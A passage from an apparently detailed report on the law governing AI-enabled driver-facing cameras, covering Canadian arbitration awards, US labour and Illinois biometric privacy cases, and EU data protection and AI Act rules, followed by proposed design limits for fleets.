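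| Incident videos shared within the company when drivers were identifiable | Banned without consent | People who knew the drivers could recognise them even with their faces blurred |

Lamy allowed the software that monitors the driver all day but banned the live feed, which was limited to ten minutes a month, so the amount of monitoring wasn't decisive. The software reports a driver only for listed behaviours, while the live feed would let a manager see whatever the driver was doing. The photos were more intrusive than they sound, because one every two minutes comes to 300 in a ten-hour shift.

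She noted that courts have compared continuous surveillance to a foreman who watches workers all shift, including during breaks and meals. HR Insider's *Consider the Legal Ramifications Before Deploying AI for HR Functions* quotes a passage that also reflects her concern about breaks, referring to monitoring drivers' "comings and goings".

Reports of the award differ on whether the cameras may still record continuously. Canadian HR Reporter includes continuous recording among the features Lamy struck down. HR Insider and Fasken instead describe a ban on keeping cab video that isn't linked to an incident and on letting staff open it at their discretion. The second reading, which would let the system analyse video continuously, fits better with the part she allowed, because software can't detect a phone unless the camera is always on.

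Coach Canada had 90 days to disable the banned features or cancel its subscription to them. It also had to restrict incident clips to the staff who need them. It may share a training video only if the video completely hides the driver's identity or the driver explicitly agrees. Each affected driver received 100 Canadian dollars. That covered only the period after the company changed hands in December 2024, because insolvency proceedings had wiped out earlier claims.

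### How dangerous does the vehicle have to be?

As far as the published reasons show, Lamy accepted that buses were dangerous enough without requiring proof of a bad crash record. Other arbitrators have disagreed about how much evidence an employer needs.

Two companies that run concrete mixers won their cases. At Innocon in Ontario, a driver challenged discipline based on DriveCam video, and the driver's union argued first that the camera itself was an unreasonable intrusion. Innocon had specific evidence of risk, because collisions were damaging its safety rating with the provincial transport ministry, which threatened the business and its drivers' jobs. According to HRD's *Not everyone wants the latest tech*, an article by an employers' law firm, arbitrator Laura Trachuk ruled that the cameras were justified. She found that the camera affected drivers' privacy, but considered the effect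 limited because DriveCam's reviewers watched little of the footage and passed on even less.

Lafarge, in British Columbia, won in 2018 with less evidence about its own record. Arbitrator Ken Saunders held that an employer using visible cameras does not need to show a history of violations if the work is safety-sensitive enough. Lafarge's mixers met that test because of their size, weight and liquid load on crowded city roads. He also found that no less intrusive measure would do, since only a camera in the cab could confirm that a driver was alert and checking the mirrors. Roper Greyell's *Safety v. Privacy* (2019), also from a firm that represents employers, describes the limits on the cameras that helped Lafarge's case. The system saved a 20-second clip only when triggered by an event such as hard braking or speeding, managers had no live view, and few of them could see the recordings.

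The drivers won at Sysco Quebec, which delivers food to hospitals, prisons and restaurants. Sysco put DriveCam units in its trucks in November 2012. They saved eight seconds before a trigger and four seconds after, and Beaulieu accepted that the company had not installed them to punish anyone. She still ordered Sysco to remove them within ten days, because it had shown no accident problem among its drivers. She also listed less intrusive options that it could have tried:

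- more training;
- pairing drivers who had been in accidents with a colleague;
- surprise checks;
- cameras that film only the road.

Sysco's lawyer argued that the company could not have proved bad driving before it had cameras, because only cameras could reveal it. At the hearing he played clips of tailgating, texting and a missed stop sign, but they didn't help much because the rule requires an employer to have grounds before it starts watching employees. A witness from Lytx, which makes DriveCam, presented figures showing that the severity of risky events at Sysco in Canada had fallen 38%. Beaulieu found the figures interesting but of little use for judging the drivers in Quebec.

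Requiring prior evidence makes sense for theft or drinking, which tend to leave other signs, but less sense for phone use at the wheel, which may leave none until a crash. Sysco had about 50 trucks, which would have three or four crashes a year at the mileage and crash rate of the invented fleet used earlier. That is too few to tell whether a fleet is dangerous or just unlucky.

One of Sysco's clips supports the union's doubts about using the camera mainly to correct drivers. A pothole triggered the recording, which showed a driver holding a phone. He said he was talking to a supervisor who had called to ask why he hadn't reached the customer yet.

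Beaulieu distinguished Sysco from Linde, a company whose DriveCams had survived a grievance in 2014, because Linde's trucks carried hydrogen. This is the least convincing part of her award, because some of Sysco's trucks were 53 feet long, and a truck that size can kill a cyclist whatever it carries.

Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, has since set a lower threshold. In *13859380 Canada Inc. (Crane Supply)* (2025), a decision about a pipe and valve distributor, it treated every vehicle rated above 9,920 pounds as a particular risk. Crane also produced a list of 14 incidents across Canada in under seven months, two of which caused more than $25,000 in damage.

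Crane's pickups were 22 pounds under the limit. Over 21 months they were involved in five of the fleet's 62 recorded incidents and caused only one, at a loading dock. The regulator had provisionally planned to stop Crane from filming inside them, but changed its mind after seeing research that pickups are more likely than cars to kill or badly injure other road users. Under that approach, Sysco would probably get past the first question today.

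A Quebec court upheld Beaulieu's award in 2017. *Sysco Quebec ordered to remove driver-facing cameras* quotes transport lawyer Heather Devine, who called the drivers "short-sighted" because people blame the trucker after a crash and the video could be the best defence. The union's president wanted the cameras removed, but he gave her view some support at the hearing when he said that DriveCam had cleared a colleague by showing that he lost consciousness at the wheel.

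### Are the people in the cab at work?

Rehn Enterprises cuts timber on Vancouver Island and drives its tree fallers to remote sites in pickups. In February 2023 it began installing Samsara cameras that filmed the road and the cab. The United Steelworkers filed a grievance the next month. The union accepted GPS tracking and road-facing video while the vehicle was moving, but objected to video and sound from inside the cab and to road-facing video when the vehicle was idle.

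Arbitrator Jacquie de Aguayo ruled for the union in July 2024. She found that the fallers' travel time resembled off-duty time in a lunchroom or lounge, where people have personal conversations. Canadian Lawyer's *Rehn Enterprises Ltd. v. United Steelworkers, Local 1-1937* identifies whether the fallers were on duty as the deciding question.

Rehn also had little evidence of danger. CLAC's *In-Vehicle Surveillance Cameras* (2025), a newsletter from another Canadian union, cites six safety reports in five years, mostly about vehicle damage. Rehn's written policy said the camera would watch for "eating, texting, smoking, horseplay". According to a news report republished by FIPA, a privacy group in British Columbia, de Aguayo concluded that the camera's main purpose was to monitor the fallers' conduct, including for discipline, and that its link to safety was "tenuous and speculative".

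Filming the driver could serve a safety purpose, even in a pickup full of loggers. But Rehn's camera also filmed the passengers, whose eating is unlikely to cause a crash.

Rehn also did not notify the workers or get the consent that de Aguayo found the province's privacy law required, and it gave the union a policy only in September 2023, seven months after installation began. The policy did not define "conduct", "infraction" or "incident", and it allowed Rehn to keep retrieved footage indefinitely. The company had not asked how Samsara protected the data. De Aguayo ordered Rehn to turn off the cab-facing cameras, delete the images and pay each affected faller $4,000.

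Rehn challenged the award before the province's Labour Relations Board and the British Columbia Court of Appeal at the same time. The Board dismissed its application in January 2025 after considering its arguments. The court then quashed the appeal in a judgment that *B.C. Court of Appeal* (Singh, 2025) dates to 9 April.

The Court ruled on which body could hear the appeal, not on whether cab cameras violate privacy. According to HR Law Canada, the Court can hear a challenge to an arbitration award only if the award's real basis is a point of general law unrelated to labour relations, the collective agreement or the related facts. Rehn argued that the arbitrator had interpreted a privacy statute that applies to everyone. The Court found that she had applied settled principles to the facts of one workplace, so it left her award in place without deciding whether the cameras were reasonable.

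### How much footage may the employer keep?

The Crane Supply case began with a complaint to the regulator, which investigated under Quebec's privacy statute. Because this route does not require a union grievance, drivers without a union can also use it.

Crane's cameras filmed the cab continuously until 20 minutes after the engine stopped, and the company kept everything for 14 days. The software sent branch managers a daily list of incidents such as phone use, smoking and unworn seat belts, without images. Only three senior managers could open the video.

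Crane had never switched on the audible alerts and did not intend to, so a driver using a phone would trigger a report to a manager but no warning in the cab. The regulator did not object. It accepted that the system prevented unsafe behaviour because reports of phone use and unworn belts fell over five months. That is weak evidence, because the reports came from the system being evaluated.

Crane failed only the third question of the test. Investigators asked a vice-president whether the company had considered cameras that save video only after a jolt. He said he didn't think such cameras were available, although suppliers had been selling them for more than 20 years. Crane later said it wanted footage of everything before and after an incident, but it gave no example of an investigation for which a short clip would have been insufficient.

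The regulator gave Crane 90 days to limit cab footage to a set number of seconds around an incident, or stop filming the cab. Crane also had to stop recording when the engine stopped and destroy the excess footage. Crane had claimed that drivers didn't take breaks in the trucks, but it acknowledged in its own privacy assessment that the cameras might film them on breaks.

Sysco had to remove cameras that saved only 12 seconds, roughly the design that Crane had to adopt. Beaulieu considered the camera continuous surveillance because it was always pointed at the driver, even though managers saw very little. Trachuk and Saunders regarded the short clips as a protection, and the regulator now takes much the same view. Their approach seems better for a system that actually discards the rest of the footage, though drivers have to trust a setting they can't check.

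Quebec's regulator also held that a company may not collect footage it doesn't need, even if every driver has consented. Amazon's 2021 requirement that drivers consent to face scans or lose their jobs would not by itself satisfy that rule.

### Which facts decide the cases?

| Case | Vehicles | Evidence of risk | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocon, Ontario | Concrete mixers | Collisions that were hurting its official safety rating | Employer |
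| Lafarge, British Columbia, 2018 | Concrete mixers | The size, weight and load of the trucks | Employer |
| Sysco, Quebec, 2016 | Food delivery trucks | No accident problem shown | Union |
| Rehn, British Columbia, 2024 | Pickups carrying tree fallers | Six reports in five years | Union |
| Coach Canada, Quebec, 2025 | Buses | Heavy vehicles and a legal duty to passengers | Employer on AI detection, union on four other features |
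| Crane Supply, Quebec, 2025 (regulator) | Flatbed trucks and pickups | Vehicle weight and an incident list | Crane kept the cameras but not continuous recording |

The type of vehicle and how much managers could see explain most of these results. Employers with heavy vehicles have usually been able to keep some form of camera, with Sysco the main exception. They have lost individual features when managers could see more than the safety purpose required. Rehn lost on both the vehicle and the footage, and it was also filming people whom the arbitrator considered off duty.

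Discipline has mattered less in Canadian rulings than the American contracts suggest. Lafarge and Innocon both won, although Lafarge listed support for disciplinary investigations among its system's purposes and Innocon's case began with a disciplined driver. Sysco lost even though it had disciplined nobody. A disciplinary purpose did hurt Rehn, because its policy covered much more than driving. A Canadian union that wins limits on recording may therefore still have to fight over how a manager uses a legitimate clip of a driver texting.

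Preparation also helped Lafarge, which notified its drivers, trained them and ran the cameras for 120 days without any discipline. At Sysco, according to the union's president, managers mentioned the cameras as a possibility at a meeting and began installing them that Friday. Beaulieu didn't base her decision on the short notice, but it probably hurt relations with the drivers.

No employer in these cases had to prove that cameras reduce crashes. The regulator required Crane's cameras to be an effective means of meeting its goals, though not the most effective one, and Saunders relied on what only a cab camera can record. The rulings show which cameras an employer may reasonably try, but they add no evidence that cameras reduce crashes.

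The penalties vary far more than the principles. A company with 100 affected workers would owe $10,000 at Coach Canada's rate and $400,000 at Rehn's. A company with a large fleet is unlikely to worry about the lower figure, so the order to switch features off matters much more to its drivers than the money.

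## What do US and European law allow?

American employers can usually film a driver without proving they need to, provided they tell the driver. European employers, like the Canadian ones in the cases above, generally have to justify the camera itself. Some US states add their own rules, and Illinois's law on face scans has cost camera suppliers millions of dollars.

### The covered camera at Stern Produce

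Jose Ruiz drove a delivery truck for Stern Produce, a food wholesaler in Phoenix, Arizona. He openly supported the United Food and Commercial Workers, which had been trying to organise the company since about 2015. In 2019 the NLRB found that Stern had unlawfully questioned him about the union and given employees the impression that it was watching their union activities. Stern laid him off early in the pandemic and reinstated him in June 2021 to settle a complaint that it had avoided recalling union supporters.

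On 13 July 2021 Ruiz parked and covered the driver-facing lens while he ate lunch, which he regarded as his own time. His manager, Nick Barr, texted him, "you cant cover the camera it's against company rules". According to Foley Hoag, the law firm that represented Stern, a supervisor was watching live video at the company's headquarters. Ruiz saw the message hours later and replied that it had been lunchtime. Barr never raised the subject again, but Ruiz stopped covering the lens.

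The union filed a charge under the National Labor Relations Act, which bars employers from coercing employees who exercise their right to organise. Under the NLRB's precedents, an employer can break this rule without actually spying if its conduct would lead a reasonable employee to assume that it was watching union activity. Ordinary observation is lawful, but "out of the ordinary" attention to a union supporter may not be.

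An administrative law judge sided with Stern in 2022, but the NLRB reversed the decision the next year. McFerran, Wilcox and Prouty (2023), in *Stern Produce Company and United Food and Commercial Workers, Local 99*, relied heavily on Barr's testimony that he opened the cameras only after a safety problem, an accident, a hard brake or a stop of at least two hours in an unusual place. None of those had happened. Barr also said he had never texted a driver about a covered camera, but a screenshot from Ruiz's phone disproved this. The board members concluded that a driver with Ruiz's history would reasonably connect the sudden interest in his camera with the union.

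In *Stern Produce Company, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (Randolph, 2024), decided on 26 March 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. threw out the NLRB's decision. The court focused on what Ruiz knew rather than on what Barr usually did. Ruiz admitted that he knew nothing of Barr's viewing habits, so he could not tell that this look was unusual. Stern's handbook told drivers to expect no privacy in company vehicles, and its driver manual required dashcams to stay on "at all times". The court reasoned that drivers who know the company may watch them at any time and for any reason cannot assume, without further evidence, that it is watching for union activity. There was also no evidence that anyone had ever done union work in the cab of a delivery truck.

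The court called the NLRB's reading of the manual "nonsense". That seems harsh, because the manual did not mention covering a lens during a break, and a covered camera is still on. But Stern would probably have won even if the manual was ambiguous, because one short text that did not mention the union is weak evidence of coercion.

Barr never explained why he had looked. Late in the appeal, Stern suggested that Barr had opened Ruiz's route to check that Ruiz wasn't driving, and that the system had displayed the video beside the map. Randolph found this explanation consistent with the record but not proven, and decided it made no difference.

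Under this reasoning, employers benefit from reserving broad powers. If a company promises to open the camera only after a crash, its drivers have grounds for suspicion when a manager looks in at lunchtime, but they have no such grounds if the company has reserved the right to look at any time.

#### What the court left open

The court decided only that the evidence did not show coercion of union activity. It left open whether watching a driver at lunch violates a state privacy law, whether a unionised employer must bargain before installing cameras, and what discipline a clip can justify. Barr had not disciplined Ruiz over the lens. The court also rejected the NLRB's finding about a written warning to a second driver, but that warning was for an offensive remark and did not involve cameras.

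Employers can still break the law by watching union supporters more closely than other drivers. Workplace Privacy Report, a blog from the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis, warns that more aggressive action aimed only at Ruiz could have been unlawful, and advises companies to train managers as well as write policies.

The ruling matters outside Washington because employers anywhere in the country can appeal NLRB orders to this court. In 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, urged the board to scrutinise technologies such as in-truck cameras, according to Stanevich, Ring and Beck in *D.C. Circuit Rejects NLRB Surveillance Decision as “Nonsense”*. Her acting successor withdrew that guidance in February 2025.

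### Illinois and the driver's face

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry. A company that collects any of these must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them. It must also tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data and must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

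Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not ban driver-facing cameras or require an employer to show that it needs one. An employer can make the written release the act requires a condition of the job, so a form like the one Amazon gave its drivers in 2021 can satisfy the law. The act gets its force from letting individuals sue without proving financial loss. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

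#### Is distraction detection a face scan?

Joshua Lewis drove for Maverick Transportation, which had Lytx cameras fitted in its trucks in 2020. He alleged that the camera scanned the geometry of his face and fed the result to software that identified what he was doing. Lytx replied that BIPA applies only to data used to identify someone, and that its software detects behaviour without identifying the driver.

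The dispute depends on two definitions. "Biometric information" is information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify a person. A "biometric identifier" is the scan itself, and its definition does not mention identifying anyone. In June 2023 the federal judge in the case refused to dismiss it, holding that Lewis did not have to allege that Lytx used his data to identify him (Rosenstengel, 2023, *Memorandum and Order*).

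A second federal judge, Manish Shah, took a slightly narrower view in a 2025 case against HMD Trucking, an Illinois carrier. Land Line's *Judge won’t toss truckers’ lawsuit over driver-facing cameras* (2025) reports his view that the scan must be able to identify a person, even if nobody uses it that way.

Under either approach, a driver still has to prove that the software scans face geometry. The older gaze software described earlier placed 56 landmark points on the face, which looks much like a geometry scan, while a neural network that labels a picture "phone in hand" may never measure the face. Lytx says its system collects no facial geometry for any purpose. None of the camera cases described here reached a trial on that question, so the rulings show only that drivers can bring such claims.

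But in November 2022 an Illinois state judge dismissed a proposed class action against Samsara and one of its customers, Beelman Truck, according to Ogletree Deakins, another employers' law firm. The dismissal is more surprising because the camera allegedly had a feature that scanned drivers' faces to identify them and assign their trips.

Carriers have also argued that federal law overrides BIPA, because Congress bars states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services. HMD said it might have to remove cameras from the trucks of drivers who refused consent, and pass the cost on to customers. Shah rejected the argument because BIPA doesn't require removal and HMD had not shown a significant effect on prices or services. Bloomberg Law's *Gemini Motor Trucker Advances Suit Over Driver-Monitoring System* (2025) reported that another federal judge rejected a similar defence at the same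 early stage in a suit against Gemini Motor Transport. In *Karling v. Samsara Inc* (2022), the court wanted a fuller factual record before deciding the point. The defence could therefore still succeed in a later case.

#### What the cases have paid

Most of the known cases have ended in settlements, in which the company pays without admitting a violation.

| Company | Settlement | Drivers covered | Payment to each driver |
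|---|---|---|---|
| Lytx (supplier) | $4.25 million | About 85,000 | $631 or $845 for those who claimed |
| Samsara (supplier) | $3.95 million | Drivers of vehicles with its dual-facing cameras, December 2016 to June 2025 | Depends on the number of claims |
| J.B. Hunt (carrier) | $976,276 | About 4,102 | About $135, estimated |
| Lily Transportation (carrier) | $132,300 | Drivers filmed by Samsara cameras without written consent | About $463, estimated |
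| Maverick (carrier) | $56,800 | 71 | $800 before any deductions |

The Lytx settlement is the best documented. The *Final Approval Order* (Rosenstengel, 2025) approved it on 25 July 2025 and gave a third of the money to the drivers' lawyers. FreightWaves' *Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case* reports that 3,599 drivers claimed, about 4% of the estimated class. Illinois residents received smaller payments than other drivers because their half of the money was split among more people. If all 85,000 drivers had claimed, each would have received about $30. The settlement came to only 5% of the $85 million that Lytx would have owed at $1,000 a driver, which reflects how uncertain the claims were.

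Drivers may receive much less than the full $3.95 million of Samsara's settlement. According to Aljets (2025), in *Samsara $3.95M Dash Cam Biometric Privacy Settlement*, the lawyers could ask for up to $2.5 million. If they received that much, $1.45 million would be left for drivers and costs. A final approval hearing was due in October 2025. The J.B. Hunt settlement had preliminary approval, with a final hearing set for January 2026, according to Gocher, in *$976K+ J.B. Hunt Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*. The Lily figures come from Claim Depot's *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement*, and the Maverick figures from Mealey's *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (2025). Maverick and Lytx paid separately over the same cameras, so a carrier can't assume that its supplier's settlement covers it.

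Two Ryder drivers agreed in September 2025 to settle their own claims, leaving other drivers free to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ryder Drivers Agree to Settle Truck Camera Biometric Data Suit* (2025). Netradyne has faced a suit since January 2022 over cameras in trucks delivering for Bob's Discount Furniture, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022).

#### The 2024 amendment

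In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case about fingerprint scans at the restaurant chain White Castle, that a new claim arises with every unlawful scan. At $1,000 a scan, a carrier with 300 drivers who each worked 250 shifts a year could have faced claims of $75 million for a single year, counting only one face scan per shift. Cameras that scan faces throughout a shift would have made the total far larger.

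Illinois amended the law on 2 August 2024 so that damages count once per person and per method of collection, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. The same carrier would now owe $300,000, or $1.5 million if it acted intentionally or recklessly. In a case against the railway company Union Pacific, a federal appeals court held on 1 April 2026 that the limit also applies to lawsuits pending when the law changed, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

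Suppliers and large carriers still have reason to comply, since $1,000 for each of 85,000 drivers comes to $85 million. For a fleet of 20 trucks, the maximum for a negligent violation is now about $20,000 plus legal costs. A signed form and a published retention policy cost far less in either case.

### Other state rules

No other state's biometric law has produced comparable camera litigation. Texas and Washington also regulate biometric data but leave enforcement mainly to the state. Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, advises carriers to tailor their policies to each state because wiretap, biometric and notice laws differ. A truck may cross several states in one shift, so a carrier may find it easier to follow the strictest rules everywhere.

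New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of certain kinds of electronic monitoring. New Jersey requires written notice before an employer uses a tracking device in a vehicle that an employee drives. California's consumer privacy law covers employees too, so larger companies must tell drivers what data they collect and why. Under these laws, drivers usually have no right to refuse the camera.

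Recording sound is legally riskier for employers than recording video. Federal wiretap law generally lets someone record a conversation if one participant consents, but California, Pennsylvania and several other states require everyone's consent. A driver's signed consent doesn't cover a trainee in the passenger seat or a spouse on speakerphone. The simplest solution is to turn the microphone off. Fleets would lose little, because the software detects phones and closed eyes from images.

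#### Laws on automated discipline

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions on hiring, discipline, dismissal and other terms of employment. The law also bars uses that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. It appears to cover carriers that rely on AI camera scores to discipline drivers. Drivers could have a claim if the software flagged people of their race or age more often without good reason. They would need some other remedy if the software misread their behaviour without discriminating.

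From 1 January 2027, the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about matters such as pay, bonuses, work assignments, suspension and dismissal. Companies must give notice before using it, explain a decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. A scorecard that automatically sets a driver's bonus could be covered. The rules probably don't apply if a manager knows how to interpret the score, reviews the clips and has authority to change the result.

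A California bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it was too broad. Its sponsor introduced a similar proposal in 2026.

### How European data protection law treats the cab

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for filming a driver, and may collect only the data that purpose requires. European regulators have held for years that most employers can't rely on consent, because a worker who fears losing the job is not free to refuse. A release signed as a condition of employment, which is valid in Illinois, would normally be invalid in France or Germany.

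Employers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests". They must have a genuine interest, such as preventing crashes, and the camera must be necessary for it. They must then weigh that interest against the driver's privacy. Systematic monitoring of workers usually also requires a written risk assessment before it starts.

EU regulators applied this reasoning to a truck camera in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, guidance from the body that then represented national data protection authorities. In their example, a transport company puts cameras with sound in its cabs to improve driving, and saves recordings only after events such as sudden braking. The regulators concluded that the company's interest did not outweigh the drivers' rights. They suggested less intrusive alternatives, including automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings and equipment that blocks phone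 use.

That is stricter than the Lafarge and Innocon awards in Canada, where a similar design helped the employers win. The guidance isn't binding, and it is weaker on fatigue than on phones, because blocking a phone doesn't help a driver who is falling asleep and emergency braking acts only at the last moment. An employer could make a better case today for a camera that detects closed eyes, but would still have to explain why a manager needs the video.

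In May 2020 Finland's data protection authority fined the taxi company Taksi Helsinki €72,000, partly over cameras that recorded sound and video inside its taxis. The company had not properly assessed the risks beforehand. The authority found that recording sound went beyond what was necessary, but it did not rule out video in taxis altogether. The case is a limited guide to trucks because the fine also covered failings unrelated to the cameras, and passengers' privacy was at stake as well as drivers'.

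Distraction software may face one fewer legal requirement in Europe than in Illinois. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company processes it to uniquely identify a person. This would normally exclude software that measures a face only to check whether the eyes are open, but it would cover a face scan at login. Both uses must still meet the GDPR's ordinary necessity test.

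#### Works councils and automated decisions

National law often gives worker representatives a say. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council can therefore negotiate over settings before the employer installs any cameras, whereas the Teamsters at UPS could do so only through their contract. French employers must inform and consult the staff committee but do not need its approval.

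The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone, as a dismissal does. The restriction may still apply if a manager only clicks "approve". In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. The same argument could be made against a camera supplier if its driver scores largely determine what fleets do.

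### Emotions, fatigue and the AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban would cover software that rated how angry or cheerful a driver looked and passed the result to a supervisor as a measure of attitude.

Fatigue detection doesn't need the safety exception, because the Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. They mention systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers to prevent accidents. They don't mention distraction, but software that checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road detects a movement rather than a feeling, so it probably falls outside the ban too.

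A system that inferred anger or stress to prevent crashes would have to rely on the safety exception. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "safety" narrowly, to mean protecting life and health but not property. An employer that bought a stress detector for safety and then used it in performance reviews would no longer be covered by the exception.

#### High-risk duties

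Under the EU's AI Act, systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance can be legal but still count as high-risk. A driver scorecard fits that category well. A device that only beeps and reports nothing to the employer probably does not. The EU already requires new vehicles to have built-in drowsiness and distraction warnings.

Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy and document how the systems work. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using the systems, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep their logs for at least six months. These duties could give drivers better evidence about false alerts than suppliers now publish.

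The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. Fleets therefore probably don't have to meet the duties yet, but a company buying cameras now should confirm the date in the amended Act. The delay does not affect the GDPR or the ban on inferring emotions.

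### Platform drivers

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that use automated systems to organise work through apps or websites, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is not working or offering to work. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must correct a decision that infringed their rights. These protections apply to self-employed workers as well as employees.

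An ordinary haulage company with employed drivers would not normally count as a platform. Amazon's delivery contractors are a harder case. Amazon organises their routes through an app, and the directive covers workers hired through intermediaries, but Amazon could argue that it is a retailer buying delivery services. National courts may have to settle the question.

Drivers' rights also depend on what their own country has enacted. A driver in a member state that missed the deadline for implementing the directive generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

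### Notice or necessity

The GDPR would treat the filming of Ruiz's lunch differently. Stern won because its manuals told drivers to expect monitoring at any time, even though Barr never explained why he looked. A European employer would have to give a reason for filming a parked driver who was eating, and a handbook that reserved the right to watch for any purpose would be evidence against the employer. The employer might still be allowed to use a camera that ran only while the truck was moving.

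The European rules are stricter but not necessarily easier for a driver to enforce. Illinois lets a driver sue for a fixed sum, and lawyers take these cases because one camera model can affect thousands of people. European drivers can complain to a regulator for free, but they usually have to prove harm to win compensation in court. Lytx's settlement in Illinois was more than 50 times the Finnish fine, although Lytx could probably have avoided the settlement with the right paperwork and kept the cameras running as before.

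## Which limits keep a safety tool from becoming surveillance, and what do they cost?

Most fleets would need to limit both what a driver-facing camera does and what people may do with its output. A limit built into the equipment works even when a manager is tempted to break it, but the employer can often undo it by changing a setting. Rules for managers can allow sensible exceptions, but someone has to check that managers follow them.

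### Limits on what the camera records

Event-based recording stops managers from searching hours of ordinary driving for something to punish. The software can still analyse every second, as long as the device saves only a short clip when it detects a phone or a hard brake. A fleet can evade the limit by lowering the trigger threshold until the clips cover much of the shift, or by fetching older footage from the device's memory, so the limit has to cover the threshold, the clip length and the memory. Useful evidence will sometimes be lost, as most of the legal experts in ATRI's survey found. Crash prevention should suffer little, because the alert sounds whether or not the device saves the video.

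Turning off the microphone keeps calls home, chats with a trainee and talk about the union private. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail regulator, considered audio recording in *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023). It declined to require it, partly because an engineer is typically alone in the cab and partly because microphones in a stopped train would probably pick up more private conversation than evidence of violations. A truck fleet without audio would lose the occasional recording of a threat or an assault. The fleet can also turn the microphone back on by accident if it later adds a feature such as two-way calling through the camera.

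A ban on live video prevents a manager from looking in on a driver at lunch, as Jose Ruiz's manager did at Stern Produce. A fleet could get around it with frequent still photos, like the ones at Coach Canada, or by requesting one clip after another. The safety drawback is losing live video in emergencies. A rail technology supplier told the Federal Railroad Administration that it would help when a crew member falls ill or somebody hostile enters the cab. Trucks could keep much of that benefit with an emergency button that lets the driver open the live view. A driver who has passed out can't press it, but a dispatcher can phone anyone who doesn't respond to a fatigue alert and send help if nobody answers.

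An automatic shut-off keeps the camera from filming people who are asleep or changing clothes. Linking the shut-off to the engine doesn't help a trucker who idles overnight for heat, so linking it to the driver's duty status and adding a manual shutter works better. The device should show a warning light if the truck moves with the shutter closed.

Rail unions and crash investigators disagreed about when the inward-facing camera should stop recording. The locomotive engineers' union wanted it off once the train had stopped with its brakes applied. The National Transportation Safety Board wanted it running whenever the locomotive had power, to capture briefings before a trip and emergency calls after a crash. Two labour organisations proposed a cut-off five minutes after the train stops, and did not object to the outward-facing camera recording for longer. The regulator left the choice to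 the railroads. For trucks, the five-minute cut-off seems the best of these options, because it would record the aftermath of most crashes but little of a driver's night's rest.

Deleting video quickly keeps an employer from building a case against a driver out of year-old lapses. The limit fails if somebody copies the clip into a personnel file, if the supplier keeps it to train software, or if the employer keeps a score based on it. Quick deletion can also hurt a driver who is accused late, when video that could have cleared them is gone. Crash footage therefore needs a longer retention period. Passenger railroads must preserve recordings for a year after a reportable accident, and a trucking company that expects a lawsuit generally can't delete the relevant video.

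### Limits on who looks and what follows

Limiting access to a list of named viewers keeps curious dispatchers away from the clips, and an access log records who opened each one. Women told ATRI about harassment by authorised reviewers, and a log would help against that only if drivers could read it and someone outside the safety department handled complaints. Staff can also get around a log by sharing a password or filming the screen with a phone. These limits reduce safety very little, as long as an authorised viewer is available whenever a driver starts nodding off, including at night.

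A ban on disciplining drivers on the basis of an alert alone prevents automatic warning letters. Employers can evade it by taking away a bonus or a good route because of an unchecked alert, so the rule has to cover pay, routes and shifts as well as formal discipline. The drawback is that a dangerous driver may stay on the road while the company gathers more evidence. A fleet can reduce that risk by taking the driver off the road on full pay until somebody has watched the clip.

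Human review catches false alerts, such as a wallet mistaken for a phone, if the reviewer looks carefully. Someone who checks hundreds of clips labelled "phone use" may start accepting the label by default. The fleet can test for this by including clips it already knows are mislabelled. Drivers also need to be able to appeal to a different person, with the video available. Reviews and appeals need deadlines because they take time, and coaching in the Virginia Tech study of seven fleets worked better within a week of the event.

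Published false-alert rates would let drivers and buyers judge how far to trust the software. A single average can hide failures at night or with drivers who wear glasses, and a small depot's rate will vary widely by chance. If four of 40 alerts are false, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Fleets should pool several months of alerts and publish the number of alerts behind each percentage. Publishing the rate makes driving less safe if a fleet lowers it by raising the alert threshold, because the software will then miss more real phone use. Fleets should also test for missed alerts by staging phone use in a parked truck or on a closed track.

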